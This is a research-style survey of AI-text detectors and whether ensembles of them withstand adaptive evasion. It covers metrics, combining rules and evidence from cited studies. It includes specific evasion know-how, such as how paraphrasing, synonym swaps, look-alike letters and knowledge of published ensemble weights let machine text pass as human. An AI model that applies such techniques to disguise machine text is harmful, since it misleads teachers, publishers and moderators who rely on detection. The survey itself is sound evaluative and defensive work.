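# Do ensembles of AI-text detectors resist adaptive evasion?

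## Detectors, error rates and kinds of attacker

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a piece of text. Schools, publishers and content moderators use detectors. Missing a machine-written text may do little harm, but wrongly flagging a person's work puts an honest writer under suspicion. Rewriting a machine-written text, by hand or with another model, can often lower its score below the threshold for flagging.

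One proposed remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores or verdicts of several detectors, called its members, into one verdict. If a rewrite evades one member, another may still flag it. In adaptive evasion, the writer learns what the ensemble consists of and rewrites the text to evade it as a whole. Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble stops such a writer or only slows them down.

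### What the detectors measure

To build a trained classifier, developers collect labelled human and machine texts and adjust an existing language model until it separates the two. They don't specify the cues, and it is hard to tell afterwards which ones the classifier relies on. OpenAI built an early one in 2019 by further training RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on the output of its text generator GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. Researchers still use it as a test target, though GPT-2 is now very old. *MAGE* (2023) introduced the MAGE detector, which is built the same way from Longformer, a model for long documents, and trained on a much wider range of machine text.

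In *RADAR*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) trained a classifier to detect AI text and a paraphraser to evade it. The paraphraser rewrites machine text and is rewarded whenever the detector scores the result as human. The detector then updates on human texts, the original machine texts and the new paraphrases, and the cycle repeats until performance on a validation set stops improving. The aim is to expose the detector to evasive rewriting before it is put into use.

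Likelihood detectors need no labelled examples of machine text. They run the passage through a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), and check how probable the tokens actually present were. Generators favour probable tokens; people do so less. Fast-DetectGPT, from Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, turns this into the quantity

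d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where log p(x) is the log-probability of the passage x, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability that the model's own alternative tokens would have had at the same positions. Bao and colleagues found values of around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human text.

Binoculars uses two closely related language models, and the reason for the second is a puzzle that Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call the capybara problem. Ask a model for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist and the answer will contain improbable word combinations, because the request was odd. A detector that never sees the request will take the improbability as a sign of a human author. Binoculars therefore divides the log-perplexity of the text (its average improbability per token under one model)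 by a cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predicted next tokens are under the other. The denominator estimates how strange any machine continuation would look in that context. For a GPT-4 passage about the capybara, perplexity alone was well above the average for human writing, yet the Binoculars ratio came out at 0.73. Anything under 0.901 counts as machine text, so the detector got it right. (Low means machine here. Researchers who compare detectors flip the sign so that a higher score always means more machine-like.)

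The remaining family measures features of writing style, such as sentence length, punctuation, the share of distinct words and readability. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, computed 22 such signals, including repeated word pairs and the density of hedging words, and fed them to ordinary statistical classifiers. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used 14 to separate human from machine text, with over 90% accuracy for seven of eight generators and 79% for the eighth, GPT-OSS 120B. Their most dependable signals were the entropy of the word distribution (how evenly a text spreads its word use) and lexical diversity, both higher in machine text. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports the opposite for diversity, describing AI output as reusing words more. The share of distinct words falls as a text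 gets longer, so differences in length might explain some of this disagreement, and differences in generators might explain more. Whatever the cause, a style detector trained on one kind of text may weight a signal in the wrong direction on another. Shan and colleagues also found that AI-edited human text does not carry the same traces as text a model wrote from scratch.

The case for combining detector families is that they measure different things. For instance, Shill and Nandi (2026) found in *Attacking Only Half the Data* that swapping words for synonyms badly hurts likelihood detectors but barely affects trained classifiers.

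### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector labels a text "machine-written" if its score reaches a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine-written texts that it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a TPR is informative only alongside its FPR. Researchers usually fix the FPR first. To measure TPR at 1% FPR, they score a large set of human texts, set the threshold so that only 1% of them are flagged, and then calculate the share of machine texts flagged at that threshold.

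AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but rather misleading about how they perform in use. For example, suppose two hypothetical detectors each score the same 100 human texts and 100 machine texts, and their scores differ only on the machine texts.

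| Score | Human texts | Machine texts, detector A | Machine texts, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 80 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 10 | 28 |
| AUROC | | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | | 2% | 60% |

Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.82, counting a tie as half a win. A 1% FPR puts the threshold at 0.9, where detector A catches 2 of 100 machine texts and detector B catches 60. Detector A ranks most machine texts above most human ones, which raises its AUROC. But ten human texts score higher than 90 of the machine texts, and at a strict FPR those few human texts determine the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 lets detector A catch 90 machine texts, but it then wrongly flags 20 of 100 human texts.

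Real detectors behave this way too. On one sample of texts, Shill and Nandi measured a slightly higher AUROC for RADAR (0.874) than for Binoculars (0.854), but at 1% FPR RADAR caught 24% of the machine texts and Binoculars caught 74%. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) looked at why in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, and found that AUROC tracks the catch rate most closely when the FPR is between 40% and 60%, which is too high for practical use.

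There is less agreement on how low the FPR should be. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, fix it at 5%, while Hans and colleagues use 0.01%. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, use 1% and say even that is likely too high in practice. The choice matters more for an ensemble because each member produces its own false alarms.

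An FPR is also specific to the human texts used to set the threshold. The MAGE detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 on subject areas absent from its training data, but with its existing decision boundary it flagged 62% of the human texts there as machine-written.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of machine-written texts that pass as human at a stated threshold. From here on, this report uses the definition in *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026), which is one minus TPR at 1% FPR. *MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts only the texts that the detector classified correctly before the attack and measures the share whose verdicts flipped. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 machine texts, and after rewriting catches only 30 of those 60 and no others. The ASR is 70% by the first definition and 50% by the second. The first counts the 40 texts that the detector would have missed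 anyway as successes, so it needs to be reported alongside the figure for unaltered text.

Much of the evidence comes from two public test collections. MAGE, which shares its name with the detector, holds 447,674 texts, including machine text from 27 language models. It has eight test settings of rising difficulty, and the hardest includes paraphrased text. RAID holds over six million texts from 11 models in eight domains, and most of the texts were altered by one of 11 simple attacks. MAGE dates from 2023 and RAID from 2024, so neither provides much evidence about text from the models of 2026.

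### Four levels of attacker

In a paraphrase attack, a second model rewrites the machine text in different words and sentence structures while keeping roughly the same meaning. Krishna and colleagues found that a single pass of their paraphraser cut the catch rate of DetectGPT, the slower predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, from 70% to under 5% at 1% FPR.

The rewrite has to keep the original's meaning, or the attack is trivial, since a text about something else could also pass the detector. Krishna and colleagues measured meaning preservation with an automatic similarity score. Pairs of human translations of the same paragraph averaged 0.76, and pairs of random paragraphs from the same book averaged 0.09, so they accepted a paraphrase as faithful if it scored above 0.76. Such scores are proxies, because a rewrite can stay close to the original overall and still get a date or a negation wrong.

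Attackers differ mostly in what they can see, and four levels cover the cases that matter for ensembles.

1. The attacker knows nothing about the detector. This gives a fixed attack: a paraphrase, a round of synonyms, a few misspellings, the same whatever detector is in use. All the attacks in RAID are of this kind.

2. The attacker tunes the rewriting to some other detector and hopes that the result carries over. This is a transfer attack. The detector whose scores steer the rewriting is the guiding detector, and one that plays no part in the tuning is a held-out detector.

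3. The attacker can submit texts to the actual target and see the score each one gets, without any view of its internals. Ranganath and Ramesh assume this kind of access for the two detectors that guide their attack, and test on two held-out detectors as well, so their one experiment covers two levels.

4. The attacker knows every member of the ensemble and the rule that combines them. An attack designed with that knowledge is an adaptive attack.

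Attackers who can query a detector do not all see the same output. Some services return only a label, and *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) models an attacker who sees nothing else. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) examines how much the label reveals for a different sort of detector, one that looks for a hidden statistical pattern that the model's operator planted in the text. In that setting, the attacker could use a yes-or-no answer only to decide when to stop rewriting. A numerical score was nearly as useful as full access, because the attacker could estimate each token's contribution by comparing scores with and without it. Other detectors may behave differently, but hiding the score clearly makes the attack harder.

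It is reasonable to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the ensemble, partly because the code for Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and OpenAI's classifier is public, and anyone who guesses the members can run copies. The assumption also reflects experience with image classifiers, where researchers kept proposing defences against deliberately misleading inputs and others kept breaking them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore asks for an attack built after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls success against non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient. Designers' own adaptive tests can still miss successful attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already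 tried adaptive attacks.

Researchers who work on text sometimes use "adaptive" loosely, for any attack that learns from detector scores. Ranganath and Ramesh call their attack adaptive, although it never faces a combined verdict from all four detectors they test.

### What it means to resist

An ensemble resists adaptive evasion if an adaptive attacker does clearly worse against it than against its best member, at the same FPR and with meaning equally well preserved. The best member is the one that lets the fewest texts through when the attacker adapts to it alone. For example, an attacker who adapts to each of two detectors separately might get 90% of texts past one and 70% past the other. An ensemble of the two resists if it lets only 30% through when the attacker adapts to it, but adds almost nothing if it lets 68% through.

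Each condition removes a way for an ensemble to look stronger than it is. An ensemble that flags more human writers will also catch more machine text, so the FPR must be equal. Attackers can evade any detector if they may garble the content, but very few if they must keep the text nearly verbatim, so the meaning requirement must be the same on both sides of the comparison. Comparing an ensemble with its average member would overstate the benefit of any ensemble that contains a weak detector.

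The definition does not account for the attacker's effort. If the attacker reaches the same success rate but needs ten times as many queries, the ensemble has delayed evasion without resisting it. The delay may still be useful against a student who has only an evening, but much less so against an organisation that can train a rewriting model once and use it on all its text.

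## Ways of combining detectors and what each demands of an attacker

In an ensemble of n detectors, detector i gives a text a score sᵢ, with higher scores meaning more machine-like. These scores locate the text as a point in n-dimensional space. The combining rule flags texts in one part of this space and lets through those in the rest, called the passing region. An attacker who knows the rule rewrites a text until its point lands in the passing region. How hard that is depends on the detectors, but also a good deal on the shape of the region.

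Designers first need to put the scores on a common scale, because the detectors' raw scores cover different ranges, and Binoculars gives AI text lower scores while the others give it higher ones. They can fit a curve that converts each raw score into a probability, or replace each score with its rank among the scores that the same detector gives to a sample of human texts. A rank of 0.99 means that the score points to AI more strongly than 99% of the sample's scores. From here on, all scores run from 0 to 1.

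### Weighted averages

A weighted average flags a text if

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ t

where the weights w are never negative and add up to 1, and t is the threshold. With two members, the passing region is everything below a slanted line, so a low score on one member offsets a high score on the other. If a rewrite raises member 1's score by 0.1, lowering member 2's by 0.1 × w₁/w₂ cancels the damage. The attacker can therefore work on whichever member gives way most easily and leave the others more or less alone, as long as the easy one carries enough weight.

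Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, took a weighted average of scores from three detectors: a RoBERTa classifier, a likelihood-based detector modelled on DetectGPT, and a classifier that uses five features of writing style. They tried every set of weights in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that did best on a validation set. The weights were usually close to 0.55 for RoBERTa, 0.30 for likelihood and 0.15 for style, with the threshold t at 0.5. At these weights, likelihood and style contribute at most 0.45 together, so text passes if its RoBERTa score is below about 0.09, even when both other scores are 1. An attacker could instead bring the other two scores to zero, and the text would then pass with any RoBERTa score up to 0.90.

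The reason to average at all is noise. Suppose each member's score is off by a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The average of n equally weighted members then has an error variance of

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose five detectors each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ = 0.2. Averaging their scores reduces the error variance to 0.36σ², so the typical error shrinks by 40%. Averaging only reduces errors that differ between detectors. If a paraphrase lowers every detector's score by 0.3, the average also drops by 0.3.

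One fooled member can also drag the average down, and this seems to have happened in a public contest on the RAID collection. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, report the results. Entrants had to catch machine text at 5% FPR, first unaltered and then after each of 11 fixed attacks that they all knew about in advance. Mobin and Islam (2025), in *LuxVeri at GenAI Detection Task 3*, entered a RoBERTa classifier that they had trained on part of RAID, and also an average of that classifier with a further-trained version of OpenAI's. They set the weights by

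wᵢ = (1/(Pᵢ − 1)) / Σⱼ (1/(Pⱼ − 1))

where Pᵢ equals 1 for a member that always gives the correct label a probability of 1, and grows as the member gives it less. Under nine of the 11 attacks, the average caught slightly more than RoBERTa alone. The homoglyph attack swaps letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, and there RoBERTa alone caught 90.4% of the machine texts while the average caught 41.7%. Invisible characters hurt the average too (86.9% against 100%). Those two attacks were enough to put it behind on the whole test, at 76.0% against 80.1%.

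### Majority, "any" and "all"

Voting rules compare each member's score with its threshold tᵢ and count the flags. The ensemble flags a text if at least k of its n members do. For a majority vote, k is just over half of n. The "any" rule sets k = 1, and the "all" rule sets k = n.

If an ensemble flags a text when at least k of its n detectors flag it, an attacker must get n − k + 1 detectors below their thresholds to pass. Under an "any" rule (k = 1), the attacker has to evade every detector, while under an "all" rule (k = n), evading one is enough. Under a majority vote of five, the attacker needs to evade three and can choose the three weakest. An even number of detectors makes evasion a little easier because a tie usually counts as human. For example, a majority vote of 14 needs eight flags, so evading seven detectors is enough.

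A vote counts only whether each detector's score crosses its threshold, while an average also reflects by how much. Lowering one detector's score from just under its threshold to 0.01 therefore doesn't help an attacker offset a flag from another detector. But ignoring the margin can also hurt the defender. If two of five detectors give a text the highest possible score and the other three score it just below their thresholds, a majority vote passes the text.

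An attacker who knows how an ensemble combines its detectors can optimize directly for text that passes, so a fair test needs a different attack objective for each combination rule.

### Sharing out the false-positive budget

The "any" rule requires an attacker to fool every detector in the ensemble, which is more than other rules require, but it also flags every human text that any one detector mistakes for AI writing.

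If the members' FPRs are f₁ to fₙ, a human text gets f₁ + … + fₙ flags on average. The ensemble flags a text only when at least k members do, so its FPR can't exceed (f₁ + … + fₙ)/k, however much the members' false alarms overlap. For k = 1, this is the union bound. If the false alarms are independent, the members' FPRs can often be much higher than the bound allows. For five members and an ensemble FPR of at most 1%, the limits are as follows.

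| Rule | Members to fool | FPR per member that guarantees 1% | FPR per member if false alarms are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Majority (3 of 5) | 3 | 0.6% | about 10.6% |
| All | 1 | 1% | about 40% |

The more members the attacker has to fool, the higher each member's threshold must be to limit false alarms, and a higher threshold is easier to stay under. An ensemble that flags a text only when all its members do can still be hard to evade. The attacker has to fool only one member, but if each may flag 40% of human texts, a machine text has to look very human to get past any of them. This depends entirely on the members' false alarms being independent. If the false alarms all fell on the same human texts, the ensemble would wrongly flag 40% of human texts.

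The catch rate of an ensemble that flags a text when any member does depends on how many machine texts each member still catches at a 0.2% false positive rate, and on how far their misses overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five members catches 45%. If their misses are independent, the ensemble misses a text with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%, and so catches 95%. If they all miss the same texts, it catches 45%. If an attack then cuts each member's catch rate to 5%, the ensemble catches about 23% when misses are independent and 5% when they coincide.

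| Each member catches (invented) | "Any" catches, misses independent | "Any" catches, misses coincide |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, before the attack | 95% | 45% |
| 5%, after the attack | 23% | 5% |

Even if the detectors' misses are fully independent, 77% of the rewritten texts pass. Before the attack, the best single detector might catch, say, 60% of the texts if it used the whole 1% budget. The ensemble would catch 35 points more than that if the misses are independent and 15 points less if they coincide.

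Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran Binoculars and Open Pangram, a trained classifier with public weights, on 1.77 million English web pages that predate capable language models, so every flag was a false alarm. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 that independence would predict, so their false alarms were essentially independent. On 2,891 machine texts from RAID, the detectors caught 72.0% and 72.7%, and they both caught 1,670 texts where independence would predict 1,512. At least one of them therefore caught about 87%, compared with 92% under independence. Their catches also overlapped more than independence would predict on the other test sets. An "any" rule would therefore have an FPR close to the sum of the two detectors' FPRs, but would catch fewer machine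 texts than it would if their catches were independent.

Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, used an "any" rule, which flags a text if either detector does, to detect machine text in Kazakh. A trained classifier alone caught 98.7% of text from the generators in its training data but only 45.9% of text from KazLLM, a model developed in Kazakhstan. Ozaman added Binoculars and set the two thresholds jointly so that the pair would flag 1% of a sample of human passages. The catch rate on KazLLM rose to 57.6%, but the rate on the familiar generators fell to 85.2%. On 50-word excerpts, it fell from 67.3% to 41.1%. On 160 texts from KazLLM and another Kazakh-built model, the pair caught 27 that the classifier alone had missed and missed 14 that it had caught, a gain that could still be chance (p = 0.06).

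Much of the loss came from a handful of human passages that the classifier scored near 1. To meet a stricter FPR limit, its threshold had to rise into the range where many machine texts also score. The sample had only 391 human passages, so a 1% FPR is about four of them. Ozaman calculates that a threshold set this way has a true FPR anywhere between 0.4% and 2.6%. A five-member "any" rule would need each detector's threshold set at a 0.2% FPR, which is less than one passage in 391. A designer would need several thousand human texts from the right genre to set those thresholds.

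### Trained combiners

Instead of fixing a rule by hand, a designer can train another model to turn the members' scores into a verdict, which is known as stacking. The simplest version is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ)))

Here vᵢ is +1 if member i flags the text and −1 if it doesn't, and training on labelled texts sets b and the weights. Because p exceeds its threshold exactly when the weighted sum exceeds a corresponding threshold, the attacker can offset one member's vote against another's, just as under an average. *FIBER* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses this version as a baseline and forbids negative weights, so an extra flag can never make a text look more human.

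More flexible combiners come without that guarantee. Lai, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Adaptive Ensembles of Fine-Tuned Transformers for LLM-Generated Text Detection*, stacked a small neural network, a random forest and a set of boosted decision trees on top of five trained classifiers. Such a model can pass almost any set of score combinations as human, including some where several scores are high. It is also least reliable on the combinations an attacker's text is likely to produce. Undisguised training texts mostly get similar scores from all the members, while a rewritten text may score low on two members and high on three, a combination with few examples in the training data. How well stacking works against a humanizing tool, software that rewrites machine text to pass as human, depends on which members the tool has fooled.

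FIBER itself is a more elaborate combiner. It keeps the full Fast-DetectGPT score s, collects yes-or-no verdicts D from 13 other detectors, and adds up evidence on a logarithmic scale:

log-odds of machine = log(π/(1 − π)) + log(g₁(s)/g₀(s)) + log(h₁(D)/h₀(D))

The first term reflects the share π of machine texts in past data. In the second, g₁ and g₀ are bell curves fitted to the Fast-DetectGPT scores of past machine and human texts. The third compares how likely this exact pattern of verdicts is for a machine text and for a human one. Multiplying the detectors' individual hit rates to get these likelihoods would wrongly treat their mistakes as independent, since some texts are hard for nearly all detectors.

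Li and colleagues handle this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Detectors take the place of the pupils and texts the place of the questions. The chance that detector k classifies text i correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ · (θₖ − βᵢ)))

where θₖ describes the detector's ability, βᵢ the text's difficulty, and αᵢ how sharply the text separates able detectors from weak ones (all three are lists of five numbers). Nobody knows the difficulty of a new text, so FIBER averages over 2,000 random draws from the difficulties of past human texts and another 2,000 from those of past machine texts. The result allows for detectors failing together.

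Because the three terms are added together, an attacker can still offset one against another, and the Fast-DetectGPT term has no upper or lower limit. That term also may not always fall as the Fast-DetectGPT score falls. If the bell curve for machine texts is wider than the one for human texts, a score far below the human average counts as evidence of a machine, so an attacker can push the score too low.

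### Weights that depend on the text

Detectors differ in which texts they handle well, so it makes sense to trust different ones on different texts. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *EnsemJudge*, did this for a contest on detecting Chinese machine text. Their ensemble has 18 members, from simple punctuation rules to fine-tuned language models. It sorts texts into types using cheap features such as length, and each type has its own set of weights. It flags a text if

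w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ + λd ≥ τ

where each vote v is +1 or −1, as before, and τ is zero in the contest system. The extra term d, between −1 and 1, comes from a larger language model that looks for signs of back-translation, meaning translation into another language and back again. It applies only to short texts, where λ is above zero.

The passing region now changes with the text, and the attacker has some control over which region applies because length is easy to change. In the published weights for short texts, one fine-tuned model has a weight of 400 and all the other members together have 390. For extremely short texts, the split is 400 to 370. In both cases, an attacker who fools that one model outvotes all the other members combined, unless the back-translation check tips a close vote the other way. For the general type, the weights add up to 1,130, and the heaviest member again has 400.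 Fooling it and the three versions of Fast-DetectGPT, which have 70 each, flips 610 and is enough to pass. These are four of the 15 members with any weight, and three of the four rely on the same method.

Wang and colleagues also considered a final rule that would override the vote when a text contained telltale signs, such as the double line breaks that language models often produce. They point out that an attacker could plant such signs, and found that a well-designed vote did not need the override.

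### Gains on undisguised text

Most published results for ensembles concern undisguised texts or fixed attacks. Ensembles improve detection in these settings, but the gains vary and depend heavily on what the ensemble is compared with.

Li and colleagues compared FIBER with 14 existing detectors on 32,000 scientific abstracts, stories, news articles and reviews, half written by people and half by ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models. FIBER's AUROC was 0.664, against 0.600 for Fast-DetectGPT. Both numbers are poor, and Fast-DetectGPT was not the strongest baseline. FIBER's accuracy was 62.0%, while the older DetectGPT got 61.8% by itself. Simple combinations of the 14 detectors did worse, with 60.4% for a majority vote and 59.7% for a logistic ensemble with learned weights. The learned weights made the logistic ensemble very cautious, so nearly 80% of its flags were correct but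 it caught only 26% of the machine texts.

When trained and tested on one kind of text at a time, an ensemble with learned weights beat the best single detector only on reviews, by 59.3% to 58.9%.

Li and colleagues then fitted FIBER on all 32,000 texts and tested it on a different collection, in which the machine texts came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. FIBER had an AUROC of 0.889 there, compared with 0.911 for a streaming variant that re-estimates the spread of Fast-DetectGPT scores from the incoming texts, and 0.922 for Fast-DetectGPT alone. FIBER had probably learned how much to rely on each detector for recent models, where Fast-DetectGPT is weak, and carried that over to older models, where it is strong. The voting baselines are consistent with this explanation, since an unweighted majority vote classified 79.3% of the new texts correctly, but a vote with weights learned on the old collection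 classified only 73.8% correctly. Binoculars alone got 85.9%, though Li and colleagues inflated that figure by choosing its threshold after seeing the labels.

Lai and colleagues found the opposite for learned combiners. On texts like those in the training data, the best of their five classifiers was right 97.4% of the time, a majority vote 97.0% and the stacked models 99.2%. On a collection with other topics and shorter texts, the best classifier fell to 69.9% and the majority vote to 65.1%, while the stacked models got between 71.8% and 73.6%. All five classifiers had the same training and did badly on the new texts, so, unlike in FIBER's case, there was no single strong detector for the combiner to dilute.

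In some tests, combining detectors hardly improves accuracy. *DWT-Fusion* (Özdaş and Osmanoğlu, 2026) compared four voting schemes with single scores computed from token probabilities. On one public test set, the best scheme was 97.27% accurate and the best single score 97.17%. On another, the figures were 76.10% and 75.97%.

Well-trained single classifiers took the top places in the RAID contest. At 5% FPR on unaltered text, Leidos caught 99.4% of machine texts with one small classifier, and Pangram caught 99.3%. The best entry that Dugan and colleagues describe as an ensemble, a pair of models that compare writing styles, caught 91.8%. Mobin and Islam's average beat its stronger member on unaltered text, by 82.6% to 81.3%. Another entry from their team, whose label lists RADAR alongside two RoBERTa classifiers, caught 24.2%, although RADAR alone caught 65.6%. The contest favours single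 classifiers somewhat, because every generator and subject area in the test was also in the training data.

EnsemJudge has the best result of the group, winning its contest with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for human and machine text, where 1 is perfect) of 0.992 on 11,000 texts, compared with 0.957 for its best member. A large part of that gain seems to come from using the right member for each kind of text. The test has eight parts, divided by length and by type of alteration, and using the best single member for each part would give an average of roughly 0.987. The alterations were paraphrasing, small perturbations and mixing in human text. Binoculars fell from 0.989 on normal text to 0.378 on paraphrases, but the organisers had fixed the alterations before they saw any of the detectors.

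The same holds for Kristanto and colleagues' average. It was right on 94.2% of their test texts, against 92.5% for equal weights and 89.2% for RoBERTa, and it wrongly flagged 5.8% of human scientific articles where RoBERTa flagged 8.9%. Fitting the weights by logistic regression instead gave no consistent benefit. On machine text rewritten by a paraphrasing model, the average got 87.3% right and its best member 75.5%. That is a large gain, but the attack was fixed and happened to leave the three members making different mistakes, which is when averaging helps. An adaptive attacker would look for rewrites that all the members misclassify, or that only the most heavily weighted member does, and the gains in these tests are not evidence of how an ensemble performs against such an attacker.

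Kristanto and colleagues argue theoretically that some weighting of the detectors always does at least as well in the worst case as the best single detector. This is true but not very useful, because putting all the weight on the best detector satisfies it. Their worst case also covers only mixtures of text generators, and leaves out a writer who has seen the weights and knows that a RoBERTa score below 0.09 is enough to evade detection.

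## Whether detectors fail on the same texts

An ensemble gains more when its members miss different texts, but an attacker can change how much their misses overlap. A rewrite that lowers one member's score may lower all the others too, or leave some unchanged. Diversity, the degree to which members fail on different texts, therefore depends on the attack. Two detectors can complement each other well on undisguised text and then miss the same rewritten texts.

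### Measuring diversity under an attack

Suppose that after an attack two members miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the machine texts, and that both miss a share m₁₂. The correlation between their misses is

r = (m₁₂ − m₁m₂) / √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two members miss exactly the same texts. A simpler measure is the joint miss rate, the share of machine texts that every member misses, or m₁₂ for two members. Under an "any" rule, this is also the share that gets through.

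The joint miss rate, m₁₂, matters more to a defender than the correlation, because the correlation can fall while detection collapses. Suppose, with invented figures, that two detectors each miss 30% of the texts before an attack and both miss the same 20%, which gives r = 0.52. After the attack, each detector misses 95% and the misses are independent, so r = 0, but both detectors miss about 90% of the texts. Two detectors that each miss 95% must share misses on at least 90% of the texts, however different their designs are, because m₁₂ can never be smaller than m₁ + m₂ − 1.

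### Why different designs can share a weakness

Detectors often fail on different kinds of undisguised text. Li and colleagues compared 14 detectors for FIBER by F1, which combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. A detector that uses how highly a language model ranks each token had the best F1 on scientific abstracts, at 0.790, but got only 0.140 on reviews. DetectGPT had the best F1 on stories. These differences come from subject matter, so they are weak evidence of whether the two detectors would still fail on different texts after a rewrite that changes the token probabilities both rely on.

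Trained classifiers may also have more in common than their architectures suggest. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) argues that training a classifier mostly amplifies a signal already present in the underlying language model. Smirnov calls this signal typicality, which is roughly how predictable a text is to a language model. Smirnov fitted a simple linear classifier to the internal representations of a model with no training in detection. On text from generators absent from the training data, the linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.831 for the fully trained detector, so about three quarters of the improvement over guessing was available before the model was trained for detection. When Smirnov compared only human and machine texts that the model represented as equally typical, the AUROC on unfamiliar generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

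Classifiers built on three different architectures also had similar false positive rates, flagging 70%, 67% and 73% of formal student essays at their default thresholds. Similar rates don't prove that they flagged the same essays. But if typicality is most of what carries over to new generators, changing the architecture won't add much diversity on text from those generators.

The argument is weaker across detector families. When Smirnov matched human and machine texts on their perplexity under a separate language model, the trained detector's AUROC barely changed (0.83), so the classifier does not simply measure what a likelihood detector measures. The classifiers also tended to score formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did not. This is consistent with Visokay and colleagues' finding that false alarms from Binoculars and a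 trained classifier were nearly independent.

### Fixed attacks that split the families

The best evidence for mixing detector families comes from Shill and Nandi. They ran nine detectors on 720 machine texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID, unaltered and after each of 11 fixed attacks. Seven are likelihood detectors, and the other two are RADAR and a RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions. The table gives the share of machine texts that each of six detectors caught, at thresholds set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

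| Detector | Unaltered | Synonym swaps | Look-alike letters | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 30% | 16% | 80% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 22% | 8% | 6% |
| Lastde | 41% | 9% | 69% | 22% |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 9% | 11% | 95% |
| RADAR | 24% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The synonym attack replaces about a fifth of the words. A synonym is usually less probable than the word it replaces, so the swaps hurt every likelihood detector. AUROC fell by 0.181 for Binoculars, but by only 0.008 for RADAR and 0.028 for the RoBERTa classifier. Invisible characters and look-alike letters instead cut the catch rate of both classifiers to zero. Log-likelihood, which averages the log-probability of the tokens, still caught 95% of the texts with invisible characters, and Lastde, which treats the token probabilities as a time series,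 caught 69% of those with look-alike letters.

The classifiers that withstand synonym swaps would add less to an ensemble than the contrast suggests, because they were weak before the attack. After the swaps, RADAR catches 16% of the machine texts and Binoculars catches 30%. If the two never caught the same text, flagging every text that either one flags would catch 46%, with a false positive rate of up to 2%, compared with the 74% that Binoculars alone caught before the attack.

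*Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier stress test, found the same split between families. Under 12 attacks that used no information about the detectors, trained classifiers kept on average 90% of their original AUROC and likelihood detectors kept 60%. Trained classifiers also differed in which attacks weakened them. The larger version of OpenAI's classifier kept 98% of its AUROC under paraphrasing but only 58% under small edits to characters and words. A classifier that the team trained on its own data lost no AUROC under such edits, but kept only 64% when the attacker interfered with the text while the model was generating it. A mixed ensemble is therefore a real obstacle to a writer who uses a single attack without information about the detectors.

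### Altering the human texts as well

Some of this apparent diversity is an artefact of how researchers measure it. Most studies alter the machine texts and compare them with untouched human texts. A detector that reacts to the alteration itself will then seem to get better at spotting machines. Shill and Nandi therefore apply each attack to both classes and report two figures:

one-sided AUROC = AUROC(human text, altered machine text)

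two-sided AUROC = AUROC(altered human text, altered machine text)

The difference is clearest for the log-likelihood detector. Invisible characters raised its one-sided AUROC from 0.752 to 0.996, but its two-sided AUROC was only 0.576, close to chance. At the threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary human texts, it flagged 98% of human texts with invisible characters, and in a second collection, DetectRL, it flagged all 1,440 such texts. Across both collections, 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and attack showed a one-sided gain in AUROC, but none showed a significant gain in the two-sided comparison.

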